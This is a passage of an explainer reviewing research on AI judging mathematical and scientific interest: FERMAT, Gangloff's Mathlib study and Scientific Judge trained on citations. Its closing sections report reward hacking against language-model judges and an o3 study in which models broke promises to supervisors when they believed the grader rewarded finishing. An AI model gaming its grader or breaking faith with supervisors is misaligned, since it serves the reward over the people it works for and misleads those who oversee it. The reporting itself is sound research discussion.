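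When the researchers asked GPT-4o for programs that pick out what mathematicians would find interesting, the programs did only slightly better on average than random choice. One of them rewarded complexity so heavily that the agent produced more and more convoluted objects, much as MINIMO did when it was rewarded for difficulty. So at least for a 2024 model, being able to describe mathematical taste was not enough to write a good measure of it. Programs by the smaller GPT-4o-mini became much better once the search could test them and build on the best ones.

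Starting from zero, successor and equality, the agent found addition, multiplication, divisibility and τ. Starting from basic arithmetic, it found powers and primality. *Can AI Learn What Makes Math Interesting?*, an online explainer of the work, is slightly wrong to describe the 24 targets as recovered from bare primitives. The agent recovered them from the starting set that already included divisibility, from which the rules can reach primality in two steps.

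Even 24 targets are only 13% of the list, and they may cover fewer than 24 distinct concepts. The researchers listed some concepts more than once so that the agent could earn a reward whichever way it defined them. For example, it can define even numbers as those divisible by 2 or as those that are double some number.

The agent missed many of the target conjectures. In the finite field, it defined x + x + x but never conjectured that the result is always zero, a basic fact about this field. Tsoukalas and colleagues think the agent missed so many probably because there are fewer correct ways to state a conjecture than a definition. The time limit may also have contributed. Thirty conjectures that each take Z3 its full two seconds would use up an entire episode, so a measure could help the agent find more targets by steering it away from hard conjectures.

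Primality was a bottleneck for a different reason. Many of the deeper targets depend on it, but by the time the agent found it, the graph was so large that the agent rarely used it. The best measures also overrated equality, which led to many redundant or empty statements. The influence term probably made this worse, because it gives higher scores to concepts the agent has already used a lot, so the agent uses them even more.

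### How much of the taste is in the rules?

Random choice still found more than four targets a minute from basic arithmetic, which suggests that the rules already tend to produce concepts people care about. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose only targets that the rules can reach.

Lenat came to a similar conclusion about AM. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) explains that AM made small changes to short LISP programs that each defined a concept. LISP is so close to mathematics that these changes often produced good concepts. When Lenat used the same method to produce new rules of thumb, the results were almost always useless, or worse. Small changes to rules usually made sense only after he designed a new language for writing them.

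FERMAT's definitions describe numbers or field elements, either one at a time or a few together, such as pairs. The definition of a group describes a whole collection and an operation on it, so the agent could not state that definition, however good its measure was. A trainer who wants new theories may therefore need to learn the rules as well as the measure, and Tsoukalas and colleagues describe how to do that as an open problem.

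### A reward for old answers

The more fundamental limit is that any concept not on the list scores 0, whether it is worthless or important. HR's new sequences would have scored 0 in FERMAT because they were new. A list of respected concepts compiled in 1831 would not have included groups, so a trainer using it would have given Galois's idea the same score as a pointless definition.

There is a case for using the list as training material. Students also develop taste by studying mathematics that others have already judged good, and they can still appreciate new theorems. The evolved measures use only general features, such as influence and examples, and don't refer to primes or any other particular concept. If good concepts share such features, a measure based on old mathematics could also recognise good new concepts.

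That could well be true, but the results don't test it, because Tsoukalas and colleagues used the same targets to select the measures and to compare them. The explainer concludes that interestingness can be learned. But the search learned how to find more of these 247 targets in a minute, and most targets that an agent can reach in a minute are only a few steps from the start. A measure could do quite well by giving high scores to concepts that are simple and easy to build on, but plenty of worthless concepts also have these good qualities.

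In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) says that FERMAT learns its measure from its own exploration, independently of what humans select. The measure does use only information from that exploration, but human selection still affects the reward, because FERMAT's researchers took most of their number-theory targets from a textbook.

### What would count as transfer

The easiest test of transfer would be to evolve a measure on number theory, freeze it and run it in the finite field. For comparison, random choice found 2.33 targets there, the preference for short constructions found 5.38, and measures that FunSearch evolved for that field found 11.34. If the frozen measure found about 10, that would be good evidence of transfer. If it found about 5, it would be no better than the preference for short constructions. FERMAT already has everything this test needs, but nobody appears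 to have published a result.

Lenat tried something similar with AM in 1976. He added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry and reported that AM was almost as productive there as in its original subject. That is encouraging, though Lenat was judging his own program. Seven years later he attributed AM's "ultimate failure" to its inability to discover powerful new rules of thumb for the fields it opened up. A measure that works on the basic concepts of several subjects may therefore stop working on more advanced ones, so a test of transfer should include runs much longer than a minute.

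Barkeshli and colleagues want an agent that adds its discoveries to its knowledge and starts again, producing something new each round. The agent only has to surpass the knowledge it started with, not human knowledge. FERMAT surpasses its starting knowledge whenever it rediscovers something. It would have trouble repeatedly building on its discoveries, since it already struggles to use primality in a crowded graph.

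A historical test would be closer to what people want to know. A trainer could list only concepts in use by 1800, evolve a measure on them, and check whether it gives high scores to concepts that mathematicians introduced later. Hindsight would be hard to keep out, because the people who write the rules know which concepts turned out to matter, and any language model trained on modern textbooks contains the same information when it writes the measures.

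To test the measure on mathematics that nobody knows yet, someone has to judge the concepts that are not on the list. One could mix the agent's off-list concepts with others chosen at random or by HR's measures, and ask mathematicians to rate them without saying where each came from. If they clearly preferred the agent's concepts, that would show that the measure captures something beyond the list. A quicker check would be to see whether the measure gives high ranks to theorems that mathematicians already single out, using data that Gangloff has released. But a high rating from mathematicians would not prove that a concept was fruitful. Lenat noted that "worthwhile" can only be judged in hindsight, and Colton and colleagues make the same point about interest, but an agent has to decide at once.

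### Rediscovery as a test instead of a reward

No direct follow-up to FERMAT appears to have been published in 2026, but *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach. Its agents propose conjectures from data and try to prove them, and the results influence what they propose next. The researchers test the system by checking whether it rediscovers known mathematics, while the agents learn from data and their attempts at proof.

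The test uses the history of a famous conjecture about polyhedra. For a cube, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and Euler conjectured in 1758 that the total is 2 for every polyhedron. A picture frame is a counterexample, because its hole makes the total 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. To explain this, mathematicians eventually developed homology, a way of using algebra to detect holes. Its Betti numbers count the separate pieces of a shape, its independent loops and its enclosed spaces. The surface of the frame has one piece, two independent loops and one enclosed space, and the alternating sum of these numbers, 1 − 2 + 1, is also 0.

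Given data about surfaces and some knowledge of linear algebra, the system formulated both ways of calculating this number and related them. It identified Betti numbers significantly more often when it had to consider whether its conjectures were provable than when the researchers removed that requirement. This is evidence for training conjecturing and proving together, since feedback from proofs led the agents to a valuable concept without a reward for finding it. Commercial language models did poorly on a similar task, although their training data presumably included a great deal about homology.

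The experiment still relies on hindsight, because people who already knew about homology chose both the data and the tools. The data were matrices recording which corners, edges and faces meet, and Betti numbers can be calculated from these by linear algebra. Aggarwal and colleagues call the task a proof of principle, and they picked a known concept partly because it is so hard to recognise whether a new one is interesting. In the version of 30 November 2026, ten days after the announcement of the Riemann proof, they still write that AI has not autonomously produced a new concept as clear and significant as homology or a group.

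## Expert taste in formal libraries: predicting which results mathematicians single out

Tsoukalas and colleagues selected interestingness measures by how well each one helped an agent rediscover known mathematics. Gangloff instead learned a measure from which theorems mathematicians single out when they write up and organise results. If a program could predict those choices as soon as a theorem is proved, a trainer could use the prediction as an immediate reward. Gangloff tested only whether the choices are predictable, and did not train a model to build theories or to write theorems that score well. Other researchers have used predicted taste as a reward to train a model, but they did so for scientific ideas and used citations as the evidence of taste.

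### Three records of mathematicians' choices

Gangloff's main collection is the 237,115 theorems that people wrote for Mathlib. Three records show which ones stood out to somebody:

1. Contributors begin each file with documentation that can list its main results. These lists contain 3,205 theorems, or about one in 74. Gangloff calls them marked.
2. The Mathlib community keeps four lists that link to theorems in the library, including a list of 100 famous theorems and an undergraduate curriculum. Theorems on any of them count as listed.
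3. The documentation of 1,684 theorems calls them by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem. These count as named.

The records overlap little. Only about a tenth of all listed or named theorems are both, and the other pairs of records overlap even less. Gangloff therefore predicted each record separately.

People made these choices for their own purposes, long before anyone used them to study taste. That is an advantage over a survey, where mathematicians know that someone is asking for their opinion and usually rate only a few examples. The disadvantage is that nobody recorded why the people making these choices preferred one theorem over another.

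### Scoring a newly proved theorem

Gangloff's program computes features for each theorem. Some describe the statement, such as its length, its assumptions and how unlikely its text is according to a language model. Others describe the proof, such as its size, how many areas of mathematics it draws on, and its depth (the length of the longest chain of earlier results it depends on). All of these are available as soon as the theorem has a proof. A separate group measures later use, such as the number of later proofs that cite the theorem.

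One of the proof features is the proof-to-statement ratio, the size of the proof divided by the size of the statement. This ratio is close to the efficiency score that Barkeshli and colleagues proposed, except that it uses the proof in the library instead of the simplest possible one. *Learning to discover interesting mathematics* (2026) selects theorems by this ratio alone. But a routine calculation can have a very high ratio, and some important theorems have short proofs, such as Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, which takes only a few lines.

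Gangloff's measure combines all the features in a weighted sum:

score(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₖφₖ(x)

Each φ is a feature of theorem x, expressed as a percentile within the theorem's subfield, so a proof in number theory counts as long only if it is long for number theory. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the weights w that best separate the theorems people singled out from the rest. Gangloff then tested these weights on files not used to find them.

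The test measures the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the program ranks a theorem people singled out above another from the same subfield that they did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

For comparison, Gangloff asked Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model from 2024, to rate how significant working mathematicians would consider each theorem, from 0 for a routine technical lemma to 9 for a famous landmark. The model received each theorem's statement but not its name, which could have revealed the answer.

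| How the theorems are ranked | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-to-statement ratio alone | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Depth alone | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All features known at once | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

As soon as theorems have proofs, a program can predict many of the ones that mathematicians single out. The features together predicted better than any single feature, and adding the judge improved the predictions further. When Gangloff also showed the judge the proofs, on about 24,000 theorems, it did roughly as well as the features on marked and named theorems and better on listed ones. Gangloff's explanation is that the judge has information about the canon, the results that people teach and survey, and no feature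 of a single theorem contains that information.

These figures are less impressive for choosing theorems than for comparing two of them, because marked theorems are so rare. With an AUROC of 0.783, about 22% of the unmarked theorems in a subfield rank above a typical marked one, which is more than 2,000 theorems if the subfield has 10,000 unmarked ones. Some of these may be just as good as the marked theorems, since contributors overlook things. But a model rewarded for reaching the score of a typical marked theorem could earn the reward by producing any of these unmarked ones.

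### Difficulty, novelty and reuse

The same data provide a check on some rewards that other researchers have used. For about 8,500 theorems, Gangloff measured difficulty by having a prover make 32 attempts at each. The prover solved 8.2% of the selected theorems at least once, compared with 17.5% of similar theorems that nobody had selected and 38.1% of random ones. So mathematicians tend to single out harder theorems. But difficulty alone gave an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.56, and it added little when combined with the other features. This suggests that a reward for difficulty, like MINIMO's, is a poor substitute for expert taste even without padding.

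Novelty was no better as a predictor. Gangloff measured how much each theorem differed from the most similar earlier result, and this gave AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.57, hardly better than guessing. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that rewarding an agent for every new state works well in a maze, but in mathematics only certain new states are interesting.

More surprisingly, adding later use to the other features barely changed the AUROCs (by 0.000, 0.003 and −0.001). A theorem can be very useful without being a highlight. For example, proofs constantly use the fact that a + 0 = a, but nobody would list it as the main result of a file. Rewarding reuse and rewarding predicted selection would therefore train a model towards different kinds of theorem, and a theory needs both kinds.

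A reward for selection could miss simple facts that a whole subject relies on. The weights from Mathlib undervalue such facts because they favour deep results with long proofs. In a test on Metamath, another proof checker with its own library, the weights ranked named results below other theorems more often than above them (AUROC 0.416). Many of those named results are elementary laws, such as the commutative law.

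### Definitions are harder to judge early

Mathlib's files also list main definitions, which include 2,735 of the 43,306 that people wrote. Gangloff repeated the test on these, treating the expression that defines the object as if it were the proof:

| How the definitions are ranked | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Features known at once | 0.609 |
| Judge | 0.549 |
| Later use | 0.677 |

On definitions, the features did much worse than on theorems, and the judge performed close to chance. Later use was the best predictor, although it had added nothing for theorems. Weights learned from theorems scored only 0.522 on definitions. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value theorems for their content and definitions for what they make possible.

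In a second test, Gangloff checked whether the features could at least predict later use. He took 7,577 definitions that were in Mathlib in July 2024 and tried to identify those that would be among the most used about two years later. The features did not improve the predictions once the program was given each definition's 2024 usage.

For a trainer, this is the most important result in the study. A trainer could give a fairly informative reward for a theorem as soon as a model proves it. For a definition, the trainer would have to either use a score that is only slightly better than noise or wait until other results used the definition. If the trainer scored both immediately, the model would probably learn mostly to produce impressive theorems, which is much the same bias that Bessis sees in the mathematical profession.

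Gangloff suggests that an agent could keep a new definition provisionally, use it to state and prove results, and then judge it by how useful it was. This seems sensible, but the agent would again have to wait to learn whether the definition was good. Cayley's abstract definition of a group would have failed even a twenty-year trial. The judgment would also depend on how well the agent used the definition.

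The study doesn't rule out judging a definition early. Contributors evidently do so, since they often list a file's main definitions when they write it, before much else in Mathlib can use them. But they are mostly writing up established mathematics, and they know from textbooks which concepts turned out to matter. Mathlib therefore contains very few definitions that were new to everybody when they were added, which is the kind a theory-building model would face.

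The later-use figure of 0.677 is not high either. An agent that waited to rank definitions by their later use would still rank the less important of two definitions higher about a third of the time.

### Choosing among close variants

A model that generates theorems also has to choose between nearly identical ones. For example, the product of two sums of two squares is itself a sum of two squares. One could weaken this theorem to say that the product is a sum of four squares, which follows by adding 0² twice, specialise it to the case where one of the sums is 5, or generalise it to products of three sums. All of these are true, but a textbook would normally include the original.

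To test this choice, Gangloff had a language model write variants of about 1,500 selected theorems and a prover confirm which ones were true. A typical group contained the original and five variants. The full set of features ranked the original first in 55% of groups, but almost all of that success came from one kind of feature, which measured how surprising a statement is given the text before it in the file. People had written that text to lead up to the original theorem, so the feature helped reveal which statement was the original. Without it, the remaining features ranked the original first in 33% of groups, compared with 21% by chance. The judge picked the original in 34%.

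Even the 33% is probably too high. Gangloff also tested the weights on a type of variant left out of the fitting, after removing the features that count a statement's arguments. The weights ranked the original above the variant in 55% of pairs when the omitted type was weakenings, 56% when it was generalisations, and only 16% when it was special cases, where guessing would give 50%. The weights reflected how the language model writes each type of variant rather than what makes the original better.

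This is a serious problem for a reward, because a generator such as STP constantly produces close variants. Even the unmarked theorems in Mathlib are ones that a person thought worth writing down, so a score can do well at separating main results from useful lemmas there and still be nearly useless at separating a good theorem from fifty slightly worse versions of it.

A model could also learn to inflate the features directly. Depth has a positive weight, so routing a proof through a long chain of unnecessary lemmas would raise the model's score. Mathlib's contributors had no such incentive, which may partly explain why depth predicts their choices so well.

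### Do models find the same problems interesting?

Some systems use a language model's assessment instead of the features. In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, the reviewing agent must also list objections to a conjecture and then decide whether researchers should pursue, revise or drop it. The decision must follow from the objections, and people can examine those objections more easily than a bare score.

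Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, compared such opinions with people's. Sixty-three people with some college mathematics, recruited through a crowdsourcing site, rated school competition problems, and variants of them, for interest and difficulty on a scale of 0 to 100. There were 18 problems in all. The researchers also surveyed 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave the same tasks to 12 language models.

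The models agreed quite well with people about which problems were interesting. Each model's average ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. When the researchers split the people into two groups, one group's ratings accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, so the best models agreed with people about as well as the two groups agreed with each other.

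But difficulty accounted for 90% or more of the variation in the reasoning models' ratings of interest, compared with just under half for a typical person. A trainer who used one of these models to judge interest could therefore end up rewarding difficulty, as MINIMO did.

The models also varied much less than people do. Mishra and colleagues measured how far, on average, one group's ratings would have to move to match another's. The distance was 9.5 points between two halves of the crowd, 12.4 between the crowd and the closest model, and about 21 between the crowd and GPT-5. A mixture of four models came within 9.1 points of the crowd. The Olympiad contestants disagreed about what makes a problem interesting, such as how much a simple, elegant statement matters. Most models gave only one or two answers to each of these questions, even when the researchers asked 50 times. A reward from one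 model would probably push a generator towards a single narrow taste, while mathematics benefits from people disagreeing about what to work on.

The most important finding for training concerns problems written by models, because a judge used in training would have to rate problems of this kind. Three models wrote 90 problems, the researchers removed the invalid ones, and 30 new participants rated the rest. The average ratings were around 60 out of 100 for all three models, so people found some of the problems interesting. But models that had agreed with people about human-written problems were no better at predicting which of these problems people would like. The best correlation was 0.34, which was not statistically significant, compared with about 0.7 to 0.9 on human-written problems.

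The study is small, and none of its participants were research mathematicians. Newer models might also do better. Competition problems are much simpler to judge than definitions or research programmes, so the results may overstate how well models would judge theories.

### Taste or convention?

Mathematicians' past choices depend on more than how interesting a result is. Famous authors get more citations, theorems are often named after the first person to prove them even if someone else later found a better version, and curricula include results that are easy to teach. Gangloff accepts this, but argues that these influences affect different records, so a pattern common to citations, theorem names and curricula is unlikely to come from any one convention.

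There is such a pattern. Gangloff fitted a single set of weights to the marked, listed and named theorems together and checked how much each prediction suffered. For marked theorems, the AUROC fell from 0.783 to 0.758. Since guessing gives 0.5, the shared weights kept

(0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) ≈ 91%

of the improvement over guessing. They kept 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named ones.

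Gangloff also found that predictions were slightly worse with separate weights for each subfield, partly because each set of weights was then fitted to less data. This is surprising given Gowers's two cultures, since combinatorialists might value different qualities in a theorem than algebraists do. But the features measure things like length and depth, so they can't distinguish a theorem that people value for its method, such as Erdős's bound, from one they value for the theory around it.

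Agreement of this kind could still reflect a shared education. Gangloff tried to address this by applying weights fitted to Mathlib to libraries that other communities built. On Metamath's version of the list of 100 famous theorems, these weights scored 0.769, almost as high as the 0.778 of weights fitted to Metamath itself. However, Mathlib's listed theorems come partly from the same list. The test shows that the features of famous theorems carry over to another formal system, but it is weak evidence that independent communities would choose the same theorems.

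Individual authors provide better evidence of taste. Gangloff looked at which results 500 prolific mathematicians stated in the introductions to their papers. The study split each author's papers into two halves and measured how the author's choices in each half differed from the average. These differences correlated between the two halves at 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same field. All these authors made the same kind of choice, so the differences can't come from different types of list. They are small but stable, and they at least partly reflect personal taste.

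Gangloff also tested whether the measure could predict later choices. Using earlier versions of Mathlib's lists, it predicted which theorems people would add up to two and a half years later, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.85. The judge did better, and its top choices included Roth's theorem and the Erdős–Ko–Rado theorem, which were famous long before anybody added them to the lists. So the test was mostly about predicting when the lists would include theorems that were already in textbooks.

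Predicting which results in research papers would be cited by later papers was harder. Across 4,244 papers, the features and the judge together scored 0.601, while a predictor that used only whether the authors had called a result a theorem and put it in the introduction scored 0.625. Combining the two improved prediction slightly, so the features and the judge added a little information about future citations beyond what the authors had signalled.

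None of these tests covers a change in what mathematicians value, such as the one Galois's memoir needed. A measure fitted to mathematicians' choices in 1831 would have reflected the taste of that year. That may be good enough for proving more theorems in an established subject, but a new theory can change which results people think are worth having.

### Does reaching new mathematics require trivia?

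A record of past choices also gives no information about valuable mathematics that no one has written down. In *Flood and Harvest*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied what it would take to reach such mathematics. To illustrate how little a proof checker helps, they generated an elaborate true equation that uses π, the golden ratio and the Riemann zeta function to state only that 1 + 1 = 2.

In this model, a generator produces an endless sequence of statements and learns from a perfect checker which are provable. Some provable statements are valuable and the rest are trivia. The generator's only information about which are valuable comes from the literature, a growing list of valuable statements. Some valuable statements may never appear on that list.

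A small example from the paper shows the argument. Number the statements, and suppose the literature will eventually list 2, 6, 10, 14 and so on. There are two possibilities:

1. Those are the only valuable statements.
2. All the even-numbered statements are valuable, and the literature will never record 4, 8, 12 and the others it leaves out.

The generator is given the same literature in both cases, so it must behave the same way in both. To cover the missing statements in the second case, it has to produce infinitely many of them, all of which are trivia in the first case. If it produces only finitely many, it misses nearly all the unrecorded mathematics in the second case.

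Li and colleagues calculated how much this costs. Let α be the share of valuable mathematics that the literature records, here 1/2. They assume that the literature works against the generator and publishes results before the generator can get to them, which limits the generator to half of the recorded part. The best guaranteed coverage is then

α/2 with finitely many trivia, and 1 − α/2 with infinitely many

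In the example, that is a quarter or three quarters of the valuable statements. But the trivia can be rare. If the generator outputs an unrecorded statement only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it will produce at most 1,000 trivia in a million rounds.

The theorem is correct, but it is easy to read too much into it. It applies to infinite runs, and any real system produces only finitely many statements, so it gives no minimum for how much trivia a laboratory should expect. It also doesn't justify a conjecturer that produces mostly trivia, since trivia can become a negligible share of the output. Li and colleagues proved the exact figures only for a specially constructed pair of possibilities like the one above. They also treat value as a fixed yes-or-no property, which leaves out cases like group theory, where a result became valuable because of what people later built on it.

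The most important assumption is that the generator sees only examples of good mathematics and is never told that something it produced is worthless. In the example, a single reliable verdict on whether statement 4 is worthless would settle which possibility is true. The paper cites earlier work showing that such negative examples remove a closely related obstacle in general. A checker can't provide them, because it accepts statement 4 in both cases.

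A model of expert taste could in principle provide rewards along the way, but it would have to be reliable about statements unlike anything in the literature. Gangloff's measure did little better than chance on close variants of known theorems, and the judges Mishra and colleagues tested lost most of their agreement with people when the problems came from other models.

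## Scientific Judge: citations as a training reward for taste

Unlike Gangloff's work, *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses predicted taste to train a model, and it covers science as a whole. The team trained a model, Scientific Judge, to predict which of two papers has more citations. They then used its choices as the reward for a second model, Scientific Thinker, which proposes research ideas. This reward is available as soon as the Thinker has written an idea, and it requires no proof or list of approved concepts. The method deals with the specification gap by assuming that good work is work that other researchers cite.

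### Picking the more cited paper

The training data come from 2.1 million papers that appeared on the preprint server arXiv up to the end of 2024. Tong and colleagues paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, since otherwise the Judge could do well by always choosing the older paper or the more crowded subject. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the larger count. Papers with 20 and 12 citations would make a pair, but papers with 100 and 80 would not. This left 720,341 pairs, most of them in physics and only 32,182 in mathematics. (Tong and colleagues' project page still gives the figures from the first version, which had 696,758 pairs and slightly lower scores.)

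The Judge is given the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out some reasoning and answers A or B. It gets a reward of 1 if it picks the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. Citation counts therefore determine its reward, as Lean's proof checking does for a prover.

The main test used 1,000 new pairs with wider citation gaps, where one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more. A pair counted as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

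| Model | Mathematics | All fields |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 71.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained as a Judge | 82.8% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, before training | 79.9% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained as a Judge | 89.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 81.6% |

The larger Judge narrowly beat GPT-5.4 overall and did best in mathematics, but trailed it in computer science. This looks far better than Gangloff's predictions of future citations, which were only somewhat better than chance, but the tasks differ. Gangloff predicted which individual results later papers would cite, while the Judge compares whole papers that differ greatly in citations.

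The untrained model also got 79.9% of the mathematics pairs right. Some of that accuracy may come from memory, because its training data probably included text about many papers from before 2025 and which of them became famous.

### Later years, other fields and peer review

Tong and colleagues therefore tested the Judge on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, using citation counts from July 2026. Training raised the larger model's score from 71.7% to 83.1% overall, and from 77.9% to 86.5% in mathematics. The smaller Judge scored 89.4% in mathematics, but that was only three more correct answers than the larger one out of 104 pairs. On papers published after the larger model's release, training still raised its score from 69.6% to 81.4%, so memory alone doesn't explain the improvement.

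Transfer between fields was weaker. When Tong and colleagues trained the larger Judge only on computer science, its mathematics score rose from 79.9% to 83.3%, about a third of the gain from training on all fields. The fully trained Judge scored 70.6%, up from 65.0%, on 160 pairs of biology papers, which the training data didn't cover.

The highest score, 88.5%, came on the peer-review test, but that test was easy. Each pair matched a machine-learning conference submission that reviewers rated in the top tenth with one they rated in the bottom tenth, and the median gap was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. An editor mostly needs help with the papers in between, which the test left out.

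The Judge also predicted with 86.3% accuracy which papers would get more attention online, such as on news sites and social media. Tong and colleagues present this as evidence of general scientific judgment, but it could equally mean that the Judge has learned what attracts attention. It isn't merely recognising famous researchers, because training still improved the scores by about ten points when both papers came from the same computer scientist.

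### Training the Thinker to win comparisons

The Thinker receives the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. It does this eight times, and the smaller Judge compares every pair of the resulting ideas. The reward is

reward of an idea = (number of the other seven ideas it beats) / 7

so an idea that beats five others gets 0.71. The rewards in a group always average 0.5, because every comparison has one winner and one loser. The Thinker therefore learns to write more ideas like its better ones, but the reward cannot show whether even the best is worth pursuing.

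To see whether training had helped, three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) compared each idea with one from the untrained model and voted on which would get more citations. Tong and colleagues also trained a version that used an ordinary language model as its judge, the one from which they had made the smaller Judge. These are the win rates for the larger Thinker:

| Judge used in training | Follow-ups to papers from January–July 2025 | Follow-ups to papers from August–December 2025 |
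|---|---|---|
| Scientific Judge | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| The same model without citation training | 73.0% | 70.5% |

A 50% win rate would mean no improvement, so well over half of the gain came without any citation data. The Thinker won an average of 54.2% of comparisons against the three voting models' own ideas, up from 30.3% before training.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that no person rated the ideas or carried them out. They point out that the three models' majority vote picks the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. But the Thinker's ideas are not real papers, and Mishra and colleagues found that models' judgments matched people's much less closely on problems that other models had written. The three models were also given the same question that the Judge was given during training. So the win rates show that the Thinker learned to write ideas that language models predict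 people will cite.

The Thinker also writes its ideas as abstracts for finished papers. In one published example, it wrote that a proposed system for reasoning about financial markets made fewer errors than existing models, although nobody had built the system. In mathematics, the equivalent would be an abstract announcing a theorem that nobody has proved. Tong and colleagues give no separate win rate for mathematics, and all three of their examples are about AI.

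### What citations reward

Tong and colleagues define impact as all the citations a paper can expect to receive, however far in the future, but the label depends on when someone counts them. Suppose one paper gets ten citations a year for three years and then none, while another gets none for 15 years and then five every year after that. A trainer who counted at any time in the first 19 years would label the first paper as better, but one who waited 24 years would choose the second. The 2025 papers in the test were all less than 19 months old when their citations were counted.

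Galois's memoir was the second kind of paper. It was still unpublished in 1840 and had no citations, so any pair that included it would have trained the Judge to prefer the other paper. The Judge would have read only the abstract, so the gaps that Poisson complained about would not have counted against Galois. It might still have picked the memoir, since it learns general patterns rather than individual verdicts, but it would have learned those patterns from what algebraists were citing then. A modern Judge would presumably pick the memoir readily, because its training data are full of group theory.

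Fashion also affects citations. When the Judge correctly predicted that a report on Google's Gemini 2.5 would be cited more than a paper on extracting information from text, its written reasoning mentioned "brand power". Matching papers by subfield and date removes only some of these influences. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains an AI reviewer on citations, adjusts for field and year but still lists topic, venue and authorship as sources of bias. *MIRAI* (2026) uses PageRank instead of simple citation counts, but that would not have raised the score of a memoir that nobody cited.

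In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) tested another signal, the standing of the journal that published a paper. This signal is available much sooner than citations, but it depends on what editors accept, and institutions can reject important work, as the Paris Academy did with Galois's.

Citations do have one advantage for theory building, since a paper can earn them for a definition as well as for a theorem. In one example, the Judge correctly picked a software library over a new method because many other projects would use the library. A good definition is useful in much the same way. But people eventually stop citing the source of a definition, even when they still use the definition. For example, mathematicians who use groups today don't cite Cayley.

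The only published example from pure mathematics is less encouraging. The smaller Judge picked a paper that proved a basic lemma in a newer language for category theory, on the grounds that it was foundational. The larger Judge picked the other paper, which had more citations, for its wider applications. Tong and colleagues conclude that the smaller model "overweights foundationality cues". One example proves little, but a trainer who wants new theories might want to keep this preference for foundational work.

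### Learning to please the judge

A model can learn to score well with its judge without representing the judge. If abstracts with catchy method names win slightly more often, training will make such names more common, whether or not the ideas improve. One of the voting models preferred a Thinker idea partly because it was "better-branded". *Debate as Reward* (2026), which describes training an idea generator against a language-model judge, reports many forms of reward hacking, including outputs that led the judge to supply the missing idea itself.

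A more capable model may also work out what its grader wants and act on that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. This is how often they broke it:

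| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader would reward. In another test, the model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

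These experiments used coding and honesty tasks, the trend varied between tasks, and o3 is now an old model. They are still good evidence that reinforcement learning can push a model towards what its grader rewards and away from what the people it works for want. For a prover, the two are mostly the same, because Lean only accepts a proof if it proves the theorem. They can differ when the reward is predicted citations. A model could earn that reward by favouring crowded subjects and sweeping claims, and if the Judge did all the testing, the results wouldn't distinguish it from a model with good taste.

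### Asking experts directly

Experts could judge the ideas, but this would be slow. Eight ideas make 28 pairs, so one pass through the Thinker's 4,000 training papers takes 112,000 comparisons. At ten minutes each, that is about nine years of full-time work for one person.

*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reduced the work by asking each expert for a fixed set of ratings. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2, and a separate reward model learned to imitate each researcher's ratings. Another model rewrote every idea neutrally before scoring so that persuasive wording would not raise its score. A further model deducted points for faults such as repackaging existing work or presenting expected results as established. These precautions address known ways to game the reward, although a generator could also learn to exploit the models that enforce them.

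The researchers' ratings contained information that language models could not supply. The reward model for the first researcher ordered pairs of ideas as that researcher did 76.6% of the time, and as the second researcher did 74.6% of the time. Reward models that imitated three language models matched the same researchers' orderings only 45.8% to 67.1% of the time. The evidence that training the generator led to better ideas is weaker. The two researchers preferred the trained generator's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, a much older model, in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons, respectively. Random choices would favor the trained generator at least that often about 10% and 29% of the time.

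A number from −2 to 2 also leaves out the reason for an expert's opinion, which is the most useful part. An algebraist could have told MINIMO's designers to drop the axiom a·b = b·a. Even Poisson told Galois in his report what was wrong with the argument.

Rewarding a model only for the right answer doesn't ensure that its written reasoning affects that answer. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that learned to skip its reasoning entirely. Its output shrank to nine tokens, and its rewards recovered to about their previous level. Scientific Judge is also rewarded only for its answer, so its written reasoning may have little effect on its choice.

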